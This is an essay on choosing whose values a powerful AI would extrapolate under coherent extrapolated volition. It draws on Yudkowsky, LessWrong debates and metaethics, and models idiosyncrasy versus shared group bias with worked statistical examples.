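# Random and Shared Error When a Small Group's Values Guide an AI

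## The dispute over whose values to extrapolate, and the two kinds of error

Some proposals for very powerful AI would have it act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected for longer, not just on what they ask for today. Working this out is called *extrapolation*, and the people whose values the AI extrapolates are the *base*. The base could be everyone alive or the ten people who built the AI. Because the AI would use the result to shape the future, a mistake in the base's values might be very hard to undo. Since 2004, writers have argued over who belongs in the base in a small literature, much of it on web forums.

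Suppose ten designers must tell the AI how much weight to give the suffering of farm animals, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the right answer is 60. All ten grew up in the same kind of town, where everyone ate meat and nobody discussed it, and this lowers each designer's answer by 20 points. Their individual histories also push some answers up and others down. One kept pigs as a child, another has never been around an animal bigger than a dog, and a third has just read a persuasive book. Their answers are 52, 31, 45, 26, 48, 37, 50, 34, 41 and 46.

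The average is 41. Quirks moved the typical designer by about seven points, but they mostly cancel out in the average, shifting it by only one. The designers' shared upbringing still lowers the average by the full 20 points. If the designers bring in ten thousand more people from the same kind of town, the average will settle very close to 40, which is more precise but slightly further from 60 than the original ten's average.

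*Idiosyncrasy* is the part of a person's error that is independent of other members' errors, and so tends to cancel in an average. *Group bias* is error in the same direction across the members of one group, but not across humanity. Suppose that 15 of the designers' 20 points of error come from their own culture, and the other five from something nearly everyone now alive shares, perhaps a habit of discounting minds that cannot talk. Those five points are *humanity-wide bias*. Polling the whole planet could bring the average up to 55, provided that other cultures lean in other directions and roughly offset one another. It could not bring the average to 60, because nearly everyone polled would have the same humanity-wide bias. Group bias and humanity-wide bias together make up *shared bias*.

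The method of extrapolation also adds *procedural error*, no matter whose values are extrapolated. If the programmers misunderstand what it would mean for a person to "know more", they may shift every answer by the same few points.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes a right answer. Philosophers disagree about what could make a value right or wrong, but if there is a standard, the arithmetic is the same whichever one it is.

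### Yudkowsky's proposal and its base

The dispute starts from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal that Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed for a superintelligent AI. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but there is a good sense in which he wants box B. CEV extends this idea much further. The AI would model what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had matured together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

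Unlike a majority vote, CEV would take into account how strong and clear preferences are, so a faint, confused preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Blocking an outcome should also take less agreement than bringing one about. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that might begin by writing its own replacement. An average is therefore only a rough stand-in for CEV, but it is enough to distinguish the two kinds of error. A procedure based on agreement tends to set aside the quirks on which people differ, but it has no obvious way to distinguish a bias shared by everyone in the base from a truth they have all noticed.

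Yudkowsky would extrapolate the values of everyone now alive, partly for reasons of fairness. He writes that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that they would be taking over the world if they wrote their own moral views into the machine. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting conditions. A programmer who thinks he should own the world can no more expect third parties to agree than anyone else can. These reasons would hold equally well if the programmers were never wrong.

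Yudkowsky explains his concern about error with a thought experiment. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and still hold all the standard al-Qaeda morals, but who fear ruining the future through some mistake they cannot see. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. "Study the Qur'an" is useless, because he would never do it. The advice has to be general enough to rescue a person from errors he does not recognize. Yudkowsky follows the advice he thinks they would give. They would tell the man not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a wiser one. Still fearing that his mistakes had marked him too deeply, they would then tell him to include all the world, since they could not get him to include only Islam.

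Most of the mistakes the terrorists would see in Yudkowsky come from his secular American milieu, and his colleagues would presumably have made most of the same ones. Adding a colleague to the group whose values are extrapolated would dilute his personal oddities but leave the milieu's influence unchanged. The thought experiment is therefore about group bias, which the proposal tries to correct by including the whole world.

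The story supports that cure less firmly than it first seems to. The terrorists settle on the whole world because it is the widest base that both sides could accept, so their reason is again fairness. Nothing in the story shows that the world's values are closer to the truth than either party's. The terrorists themselves don't believe the world's values are closer, since only a quarter of the world is Muslim, and Yudkowsky has them count on extrapolation to bring the rest to their view.

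He also relies on extrapolation to catch errors that nearly everyone makes. He recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks which normal practice of today will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Consulting a wider group of living people would not catch such a mistake. He also expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

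A questioner asked Yudkowsky whether a rare, wise group might be a better guide than everyone. He replied by asking what happens if our best are not good enough. Their values would then need further extrapolation, and if extrapolation can improve theirs enough, why not extrapolate everyone's? This is a good answer to people who want to pick the wise, but it also weakens the accuracy argument for including everyone. If extrapolation can repair the values of an average person, it can presumably repair those of ten designers, and the choice of base then hardly matters for accuracy. A wide base matters for accuracy only to the extent that some group bias survives extrapolation.

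One remark in the 2004 text looks like a statistical argument for a large base. Yudkowsky is responding to the worry that an AI might be unable to model people in detail without the models becoming conscious. He grants that cruder models would limit what the AI could predict about any individual, but suggests that it might predict a planetary population much more reliably. For example, it might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated humanity would agree to some proposition.

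That is a claim about forecasting the answer, and the answer could still be wrong. In the designers' case, it corresponds to knowing that the average is 40 and not 41. Yudkowsky says in the same reply that a ban on conscious simulations might itself create systematic biases, for instance about which simulations count as conscious. This would be procedural error, and a larger base would not reduce it, because the AI would use the same crude method on everybody.

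His better argument from accuracy comes in a passage on why people's wishes might agree at all. He says that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Indians and Pakistanis, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so the wishes of Gandhi and King add up while the hatreds cancel. A base that includes both sides of a feud therefore loses the hatred, while a base from one side keeps all of it. Here group biases cancel across groups as quirks cancel across people. But this only works for biases that other groups hold in the opposite direction. If most cultures undervalue farm animals, there may be no group of comparable size that overvalues them.

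Yudkowsky also describes the most awkward case for his own side, in which only 20 percent of humanity is nice, or would become nice on extrapolation. The other 80 percent might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to change the procedure to prevent it, since any such change adds complexity and might rule out something wiser than the person making the change. He would allow an off switch, perhaps a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only say yes or no, and at most about three attempts at a different design. If the 80 percent are wrong, a wide base introduces an error that a well-chosen narrow one would have avoided.

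### The case for a selective base

The fullest early argument for a narrow base came from Phlebas (2011), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, posted that October, compared four options: one CEV for all humans, a separate one for each human, one that extrapolates a single person on behalf of everybody, and one that extrapolates a limited group on behalf of everybody. Phlebas preferred the limited group and suggested the living Nobel laureates, except Peace Prize winners.

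A single person is unsuitable, on this view, because he or she might be a psychopath. In a larger group "the law of large numbers applies and the risk diminishes". Under that law, the average of many independent draws tends to be close to the average of the population they come from. The argument is sound for rare bad members, even when the group is small. If one person in a hundred is a psychopath and ten people enter the base independently, the chance that psychopaths form a majority is about one in five billion.

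The law of large numbers brings the group's average toward the average of the population its members come from. If the base is Nobel laureates, adding more of them won't average out whatever moral leanings go with a successful career in science. One critic in the thread described the prize as roughly an award for Western academic achievement. Phlebas had found a good protection against the idiosyncrasies of individual laureates, but not against the leanings they share.

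The argument about signal has the same problem. Phlebas reasoned that similar people have fewer directly conflicting goals, so the AI would find it easier to extract any answer from them at all, whereas the noise of humanity as a whole might drown out the finer values of a select group. Extraction probably would be easier, but a homogeneous group may agree either because its members have all seen something correctly or because they all lean the same way, and the signal is equally clear in both cases. If the ten designers had smaller quirks, their answers would cluster more tightly around 40, which would make them easier to read without reducing their shared error.

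Phlebas's practical points are stronger. Scanning seven billion brains may be impossible even if scanning one is possible, some people will refuse, and a failed attempt would have disrupted the whole world for nothing. In the thread, Phlebas added that programmers could study a small group in great detail, running tests and trials, and would be less likely to botch the extrapolation. This argument concerns procedural error, and it implies that narrowing the base might lower one kind of error while raising another. Phlebas claimed only that a universal CEV, built by fallible people, is not *by definition* the best approximation to what humanity would ideally want. That is logically correct, though one might doubt that programmers would handle everyone badly and laureates well.

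Phlebas wrote that the main danger of extrapolating from a small group is that the laureates "might all come under the influence of a single person or ideology" that serves wider humanity badly. He thought their civilized habits and dedication to science outweighed this risk. One commenter thought the risk was much larger, and warned against extrapolating a "demographically, neurologically and ideologically similar group with unusually large egos". Another pointed out that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which CEV already supplies by extrapolating what people would think if they were smarter. The same commenter saw little reason to link great science with good character.

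The commenter who worried about similarity proposed choosing the subset by lottery instead. The idea deserved more attention than it got, because the post treats a small base and a homogeneous one as the same thing, and a lottery among all living people would produce a small base that isn't homogeneous. Its members would bring group biases, but different ones, so the remaining error would be mostly sampling luck, which shrinks as the sample grows. Nearly all of the practical arguments for a small base also support a lottery, although Phlebas noted that somebody would still have to list every human being, including members of uncontacted tribes, and get the winners to comply. Only the argument from a clear signal favors people who resemble one another, but their agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

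Phlebas offered a compromise, a select group plus some people chosen at random, but regarded inclusiveness for its own sake as a matter of warm feelings that should give way to whatever produced the best result. The commenter answered that the concern was the result, which might be hostile to people outside the base. The commenter also argued that if the AI could be trusted to pick out only the members' altruistic wishes, choosing such a narrow group would hardly make the programming easier. Phlebas replied, fairly, that universal inclusion protects small minorities only if the procedure is very sensitive to objections from a few people, and that such a sensitive procedure may never find enough agreement to do anything.

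In response to the al-Qaeda thought experiment, Phlebas agreed that one would want al-Qaeda to extrapolate the values of all humanity, but argued that one need not do the same if one judges that al-Qaeda's chosen group is worse than humanity and that Nobel laureates are better. This is at least a coherent reply to the fairness argument. It doesn't answer the argument about error, because the judgment that laureates are better comes from the same person whose unseen errors are in question. A programmer from an academic, Western background who picks academics from Western universities has no independent check on the choice. Everyone has to judge from some background, and the lack of a check doesn't prove that the choice is bad, but it is a reason to expect the chooser's group bias to reappear in the group whose values are extrapolated.

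### Extrapolating only the designers

Some commenters went further. One saw no reason, apart from political pressure, for the creators to extrapolate anyone's values but their own, since the result would by definition be optimal for them. A commenter called wedrifid held that any other preference was absurd, and that the reason to include other people was to win their cooperation. Another argued that a chooser never does worse by using his own extrapolated wishes instead of humanity's. If the two conflict, he gets less by using humanity's, and if they are identical, or different but compatible, he loses nothing by using his own.

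This need not be selfish. If the designers care about everyone, their extrapolated selves would too, and if consulting all of humanity is a good idea, those selves can find that out and do it. Phlebas objected that a team has no single set of interests for the outcome to be optimal for. Any one programmer would rather the AI extrapolate a thousand kind strangers than himself and 999 psychopaths. This objection is a problem for the words "by definition", but a lone designer, or ten very similar ones, could dismiss it.

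Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article also on LessWrong, discusses the argument more fully. LessWrong lists Yudkowsky as the first editor and dates the last update to August 2023. The article first explains why the base should not include all mammals. Including them might be an irreversible mistake, and their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If humans ought to care about mammals, extrapolated humans will do so anyway. The article then admits that the same reasoning would let the project's contributors leave out the rest of humanity.

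Arbital's answer is that people, unlike other mammals, can fund the project, permit it, or get angry at a team that tries to take over the world. "Everyone now alive" is therefore a Schelling point, a choice on which people can converge without negotiation because it stands out. Someone who extrapolates only their friends' values is being a jerk to everyone else. This argument is about fairness and keeping the peace, and it would still hold if the contributors' values were perfect.

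The contributors still get a safeguard against the 80 percent. The AI would extrapolate everyone's values, then extrapolate the contributors' values alone, weighted by contribution, and let the extrapolated contributors accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI would try again, excluding any part of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would be carried out with no concern for others. The extrapolated contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would shut the system down. Because they can only reject an outcome, their group bias can do less harm, though it can still do some. In Arbital's example of a biased inspector, the ancient Greeks look over the output of a well-made CEV and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat.

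A comment on the Arbital page disputes that the Schelling point exists. Alice may want equal weight for each living person, but Carol, who is rich, wants weight by current influence, Dennis wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Equal weight would also sharply cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it might not avoid a conflict with them. If the commenter is right, fairness alone does not settle which base to use, and the choice depends more on which one would lead to the smaller error.

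The designers-only argument has a weakness that Arbital's answer does not address. Its three cases score every outcome by the chooser's own extrapolated wishes. If the influence of the chooser's upbringing survives extrapolation, it affects both the outcome and the scoring, so the comparison cannot reveal it. Suppose that reflection leaves the ten designers at 40. Their extrapolated selves will approve of a future built on 40 and count humanity's 55 as a loss of 15 points. The designers could still avoid this error without knowing that the answer is 60, if they suspected that ten people from one kind of town lean the same way and passed the question to a wider group. Whether they would suspect this depends on what extrapolation does to the effects of a common upbringing.

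## What a group's values would have to depart from to be mistaken

If a poll predicts that a candidate will win 52 percent of the vote and she wins 49, people can agree that the poll was off by three points because officials count the ballots. There is no equivalent count for how much weight the suffering of farm animals deserves. The ten designers' average of 41 was 19 points too low only because the example stipulated that the right answer was 60. Without that stipulation, anyone who calls the average mistaken has to say what it should match.

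To be correct, the designers' values might have to match a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks of it (*independent truth*). They might instead have to match what the designers themselves would endorse after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, no errors of reasoning and as much time as they needed (*the group's own reflection*), or what humanity would endorse after ideal reflection (*humanity's reflection*).

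We can compare them using the earlier numbers and assuming that reflection changes nobody's values, so the designers stay at 41 and humanity's average stays at 55.

| Standard | Right answer | Error in the designers' 41 | Effect of consulting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent truth | 60 | 19 points too low (group bias −15, humanity-wide bias −5, quirks +1) | Raises the answer to 55, leaving humanity-wide bias |
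| The group's own reflection | 41 | None | Moves the answer 14 points away from the standard |
| Humanity's reflection | 55 | 14 points too low (group bias −15, quirks +1) | Removes the whole error |

Every kind of error can occur if the standard is an independent truth. If the standard is the group's own reflection, a leaning or quirk that survives reflection is not an error. The designers can still be wrong because they haven't finished reflecting. If learning more about pigs would move them from 41 to 48, they are now seven points off. The AI can also extrapolate their values incorrectly. If it computes 45 when they would have reached 48, it makes a procedural error of three points.

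If the standard is humanity's reflection, humanity-wide bias is zero by definition, because a leaning that everyone would keep on reflection is part of the standard. A blind spot that everyone has today but would lose on reflection still counts as a mistake, though only as unfinished reflection. Consulting everyone also removes group bias by definition, since the groups' departures from humanity's average, weighted by their size, add up to zero. If the standard is independent truth, errors are distances from the truth, and they need not cancel. In the example, humanity's average is five points too low, and this humanity-wide bias remains even when everyone is consulted.

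### Truth that does not depend on attitudes

Moral realism is the philosophical view behind independent truth. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines realists as holding that people who make moral judgments are trying to report facts, and that such facts exist, so some of the judgments are true. On this view, a designer who says that a pig's pain matters little is making a claim that may be wrong, not just expressing a taste.

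This definition leaves open what the facts depend on. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that academic philosophers often count even subjectivism, the view that moral facts depend on people's preferences, as a "non-robust" kind of realism. Independent truth requires the robust kind. Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) separates the two kinds with a version of the question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, asking whether we value things because they are valuable or they are valuable because we value them. Only on the first view could all of humanity reflect perfectly and still be wrong about pigs.

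It is hard to know where the truth lies. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) challenges every realist theory of value to explain how attitudes so heavily shaped by evolution could be related to truths independent of them.

Knowing the moral truth also might not make people care about it. On some views, a person can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. The designers might then come to believe that 60 is correct and still want an AI that acts on 41. On other views, moral belief always motivates people to some degree, but Forethought suggests that people might then avoid learning truths that would leave them worse off. Since extrapolation aims at what people would *want*, better moral knowledge in the base might not change what the AI does.

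### What the group would endorse after ideal reflection

Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The drink wouldn't be good for him, and a natural explanation is that he wouldn't want it if he knew what it was. But a woman who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, even though a fully informed version of her would already know them and have no wish to look. So philosophers ask what the informed version would want the ordinary person to want. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, this adviser has full and vivid information about the person and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning.

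Philosophers call these ideal-advisor theories. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that compares them with Yudkowsky's proposal, crazy88 and a co-author trace them to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. The theories mostly concern what is good *for the person*, but the suffering of pigs is bad for pigs, so judging the designers' 41 requires extending the idea to everything an ideal designer would want, including for others. Arbital makes that extension and identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given moment, with what that speaker's mind would want after extrapolation.

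One of the four objections David Sobel raised to ideal advisors in 1994 is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal versions, and they may disagree. Suppose the answer of 52 came from the designer who kept pigs as a child. If extrapolating from her outlook at age ten leads to 80 and extrapolating from her outlook at forty leads to 50, her answer is badly wrong by the first result and nearly right by the second.

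Two further objections assume that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person for judging another. The adviser would then have to live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. The first objection is that remembering a life may be so unlike living it that the adviser still misjudges it. The second is that the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to perfection might not be a reliable judge of a pig's life or an ordinary human one. It might see ordinary human life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

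crazy88 and the co-author answer with a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. They think that this avoids the first three objections but not obviously the fourth. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. Another disputed that living a life gives authority to judge it, since a heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea and that is no reason to supply it.

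The post's more general defense is that ideal-advisor theories define value, whereas CEV is only a way of finding out what people value, so it can be imperfect. This helps someone building an AI, but not someone trying to define error. If ideal reflection is only evidence, the standard for error must be something else, perhaps independent truth. If ideal reflection is itself the standard, it has to deliver a definite verdict, and Sobel's objections apply in full.

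Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal adviser's wishes may not. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, but if she has none herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary self's craving for chocolate would move someone who hates it. Likewise, an adviser who fully understood a pig's fear might need a sympathy that the designers lack. The figure of 41 may be far too low if the idealization includes that sympathy, but correct if it doesn't.

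Rosati also doubted that the adviser is a coherent idea. She argued that someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would be so changeable that she had no personality left from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, and that Rosati's arguments concern advisers who know *everything* about the options. They might not apply to an adviser who knows all that the person is capable of knowing. Under that standard, the designers also wouldn't be faulted for missing what they could never have grasped.

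Somebody has to choose many other details of the idealization. Forethought lists how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences, how to weigh intuitions against simplicity, which arguments should persuade, and how far reflection may carry a person from where they began. It also suspects that many people would find their idealized self undesirably alien, and refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on this point. If the designers choose the details, their choice may be as parochial as their view of pigs, but leaving it to their ideal selves requires someone to decide first which selves are ideal. A person's approval of their own idealization afterward proves little, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

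As Greif explains Street's own theory, Humean constructivism, a person has a reason to do something when her judgment that she has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments. The theory doesn't need an adviser. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. Neither value is mistaken. The first organism makes a mistake if it unknowingly eats a poisonous plant, but the second would have reason to eat the same plant. A creature with several values can also be mistaken in holding one that its other values count against.

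The designers' indifference to animals would therefore be a mistake only if it depended on a false belief that pigs feel little pain, or if it clashed with their own conviction that pain is bad whoever feels it. Greif gives an extreme case, Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to inflict as much pain as possible and has his facts right. On Street's theory, this Caligula has most reason to torture.

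Greif thinks the theory leaves even less room for error than Street supposes. In his example, Alex values his health above smoking and knows it, but says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. Alex may have betrayed his values or changed them. Greif finds no way within the theory to tell which, and concludes that the theory can't posit a mistake. That seems too quick, since a difference can exist even if no one can detect it. Still, an undetectable difference is of little use in measuring the designers' error.

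Another of Greif's objections is more troubling for extrapolation. An early mistake in reflection can change the standard by which anyone would later recognize it as a mistake. Suppose a designer has some concern for pigs, and her other values support it. She reasons badly, decides that the concern is misplaced and drops it. Her remaining values may now support indifference, so she would see nothing to correct.

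Kantian constructivists would disagree with much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes their view that moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and bind all rational beings. If they are right, every group that reflected ideally would find the same obligations, and a local leaning that violated them would be an error by the group's own standard. Street denies that reasoning alone commits anyone to such obligations.

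### What humanity would endorse after ideal reflection

Arbital's argument for leaving mammals out of the base is the clearest statement of the view that humanity's reflection sets the standard. If extrapolated humans don't decide to care about animals, Arbital concludes, "it wasn't right". On this view, the five points between humanity's 55 and 60 in the example are not an unnoticed error, because no separate standard makes 60 the correct value.

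It is less clear why the designers' values should be judged against what everyone else would conclude on reflection. Arbital offers an analogy with two scientists. One believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other believes it is a million times smaller. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass by methods they share. The analogy is most convincing if there is a moral fact to discover, as there is a fact about the electron's mass. Arbital grants that people probably don't all "embody" the same moral questions. If they don't, humanity's verdict may be the answer to a different question from the designers'. Fairness may still be a good reason to follow it, but the designers' distance from 55 would then measure how much they were imposing on others, and wouldn't show that they had misjudged pigs.

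Humanity's verdict also depends on the rule for combining the views of people who still differ after reflection. The example used an average. According to Arbital, even a small minority strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most other people wouldn't gain much from the cruelty. If the rule gave that much weight to strength of feeling, humanity's verdict could be well above 55, and the designers' error would be larger even though no one had changed their mind.

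The differences between people's values might be large. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, one might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems and the other might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. The page also includes the caveat that people might substantially agree after extensive reflection. If they wouldn't, "what humanity would endorse" depends heavily on how their values are combined, and so does the size of anyone's error.

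Even Arbital doesn't always treat humanity's reflection as the standard. It would let the project's contributors reject what a cruel majority of extrapolated humanity chose, because the result is not "ideally righter" from the contributors' own perspective. If humanity's reflection were the standard, they would be mistaken to reject that choice.

### Whether "bias" only names disagreement

An anti-realist might say that none of this is "bias". The designers give animals 41 and the world gives them 55, and to call the difference an error is to take the world's side. This objection comes most naturally from simple subjectivism, the view that to call an act wrong is to report one's own attitude to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* uses the example of eating meat, which Jane calls wrong and Eric calls permissible. On this view both statements can be true, because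 each correctly reports whether the speaker disapproves. A group whose members all share Eric's attitude would therefore not be mistaken in calling it permissible.

Jane and Eric, however, think they are contradicting each other. A common objection to simple subjectivism, dating back to G. E. Moore in 1912, is that it turns plain cases of moral disagreement into merely apparent ones. Realists add that people can discover that their disapproval, however genuine, was misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* also questions whether moral progress or backsliding makes sense without some authoritative standard. Disagreement alone doesn't refute realism, since people disagree about many subjects where nobody doubts that there are facts.

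The appeal to progress is weaker than it looks, because people judge the past by values that the past produced. As Forethought observes, it is trivial that values have trended toward modern ones. Even the trend is hard to call progress in the treatment of animals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

The anti-realist complaint is sound against anyone who infers an error merely from the gap between 41 and 55. It doesn't rule out error, because most anti-realists still recognize mistakes of fact, inconsistency and unfinished reflection. The designers' upbringing might even lead to such a mistake. Suppose they learned that growing up in another town would have put them at 60. Their leaning is mistaken by their own standard if they would be dismayed and would want their view not to depend on such an accident,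 but not if they wouldn't mind.

### Why shared bias looks like consensus

Individual quirks show up as disagreement within a group. The designers' answers range from 26 to 52, so if there is one right answer, most of them must be wrong. Even without knowing the right answer, we can use the spread to get a rough idea of how far those quirks could have shifted the average.

A leaning that all the designers share doesn't show up in their ten answers. If every answer were 20 points higher, the average would rise from 41 to 61, but the differences between the designers would stay the same. So no calculation on the ten numbers alone can distinguish a group that is close to the truth from one that is 20 points below it. To the designers, the shared leaning looks like something sensible people agree on.

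To detect a bias they share, the designers have to compare their values with those of people outside the group. If the rest of the world averages 55, the designers learn that at least one side is biased, but they can't tell which one. If the standard is what humanity would value on reflection, a comparison made after everyone has reflected shows whether the group is biased. If the standard is a truth independent of what anyone values, the comparison is only evidence, and its strength depends on whether the outsiders have biases of their own. If the standard is what the group itself would value on reflection, the comparison matters only if it brings up facts or arguments that the designers would accept on reflection.

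If all humans share a bias, there are no living outsiders whose values could reveal it. Arbital suggests comparing people's current moral beliefs with those they would hold after reflection. It asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had programmed a superintelligence. They could have told it to look for changes in moral belief that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This could expose a universal error that reflection would correct, but would miss one that persists after reflection.

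Agreement across groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought notes that health and wealth serve almost any goal, so people with very different ultimate values will endorse both. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people haven't yet done much moral reflection, so their views may be close because they started close, which is little evidence that they would still agree after reflecting much more.

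Indifference to animals is especially hard to detect. Forethought argues that societies moved away from cruelty and discrimination against many groups of people because those groups protested, went on strike and built movements. They supplied the outside comparison themselves. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, but chickens can't protest or organize, so the designers would have to find people willing to disagree with them on the chickens' behalf.

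## What averaging and voting remove, in theory

Averaging the ten designers' answers removed most of their individual quirks but left everything they had in common. In general, how well averaging works can be calculated from the size of each kind of error and the number of people and groups in the base.

### One question with a numerical answer

Suppose that a question has a numerical answer, such as the weight to give animal suffering, and that some standard makes one answer right. Treat each person's view as the right answer plus a humanity-wide offset, s, a group offset and a personal offset, which stand for humanity-wide bias, group bias and idiosyncrasy. Group offsets average to zero across groups, because any common remainder would belong in s. Personal offsets average to zero within a group for a similar reason. Write τ for the typical size of a group offset and σ for the typical size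 of a personal one. (Both are standard deviations: square the offsets, average the squares and take the square root.)

Suppose an AI averages the views of m people from each of G groups. The expected squared error is the squared distance between that average and the right answer, averaged over all the bases the AI might have drawn. Squaring prevents upward errors in some bases from cancelling downward errors in others, and it keeps the algebra easy.

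Everyone's view contains s, so the average contains all of it, which contributes s². The group offsets partly cancel. If you add up G of them and square the total, you get G squares, worth τ² each on average, plus products of different groups' offsets. Those products average to zero, since one group's offset carries no information about another's. The total therefore has an expected square of Gτ². Dividing the total by G to get an average divides its square by G², which leaves τ²/G. The same steps for the Gm personal offsets give σ²/(Gm). So:

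expected squared error = s² + τ²/G + σ²/(Gm)

Take s = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 3, so that quirks are three times as large as the other offsets.

| People in the base | Humanity-wide bias | Group bias | Idiosyncrasy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Ten from one group | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| A hundred from one group | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| Ten, each from a different group | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
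| A hundred, ten from each of ten groups | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.19 |

Going from one person to ten removes most of the error, even if all ten come from the same group. Going from ten to a hundred within that group reduces the error by only another 0.81. Ten people from ten different groups leave an error of 2, the same as an unlimited number from one group. The error never falls below 1, however many people or groups are included.

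The formula assumes that group offsets are independent. Two towns in the same country probably lean in similar directions, so ten neighboring towns would cancel less of each other's bias than ten groups from around the world. The formula also assumes that the AI draws a few groups from a great many. If the base includes every group in proportion to its size, group bias disappears.

### How large a group must be before its common leaning dominates

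What matters for a single group is how τ compares with σ. The between-group share, ρ, puts the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example, ρ is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so a tenth of all variation in people's views lies between groups. ρ is also the correlation between the views of two people from the same group. Surveys can estimate ρ for people's actual values, but not s.

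With ρ we can work out how many independent people a group is worth. Leave s aside for the moment, since it affects every base equally. The average of n people from one group has an expected squared error of τ² + σ²/n. If the same number of people came from n different groups, it would be (τ² + σ²)/n. The effective sample size is the number of people from different groups who would match the accuracy of the actual group. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives:

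effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, ten people are equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent people. A hundred people from the same group are equivalent to 9.2, and a thousand to 9.9. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) established the general result that a set of estimates with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

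Group bias contributes τ² whatever the group's size, while leftover idiosyncrasy contributes σ²/n. Group bias is therefore larger once n exceeds σ²/τ², which equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. In the example, both contributions equal 1 with nine people, and group bias is larger with ten or more. If humanity-wide bias counts too, shared bias is already larger with five people, since 9/5 is less than 2.

| ρ | Ten people are worth | A hundred people are worth | Ceiling | Group bias dominates above |
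|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 99 people |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 19 people |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 9 people |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 people |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 person |

At the crossover, a group has exactly half the effective sample size it could approach by adding members. A team of nine with ρ = 0.1 is equivalent to five independent people, and adding more people from the same population could raise that to at most ten.

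Whether group bias dominates in a base of ten therefore depends on ρ. At a ρ of 0.05, the members' quirks are still the larger source of error, while at 0.3, group bias is larger once the base has three members. The ten designers were an extreme case, because their group bias of 15 points was about twice the size of a typical quirk and would have dominated even in a base of one. These comparisons describe groups on average. A particular group may happen to have a group bias near zero, in which case its quirks matter more at almost any size.

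The value of ρ for people in general may not apply to a team whose members chose one another. Suppose founders recruit people who think as they do. This sorts people into teams without changing anybody's view, so the total variation, τ² + σ², stays at 10. If the sorting halves the variation within teams, from 9 to 4.5, the variation between teams rises from 1 to 5.5. With the team as the group, ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The expected squared error for ten people rises from 2.9 to 6.95, and it stays above 6.5 however large the team becomes.

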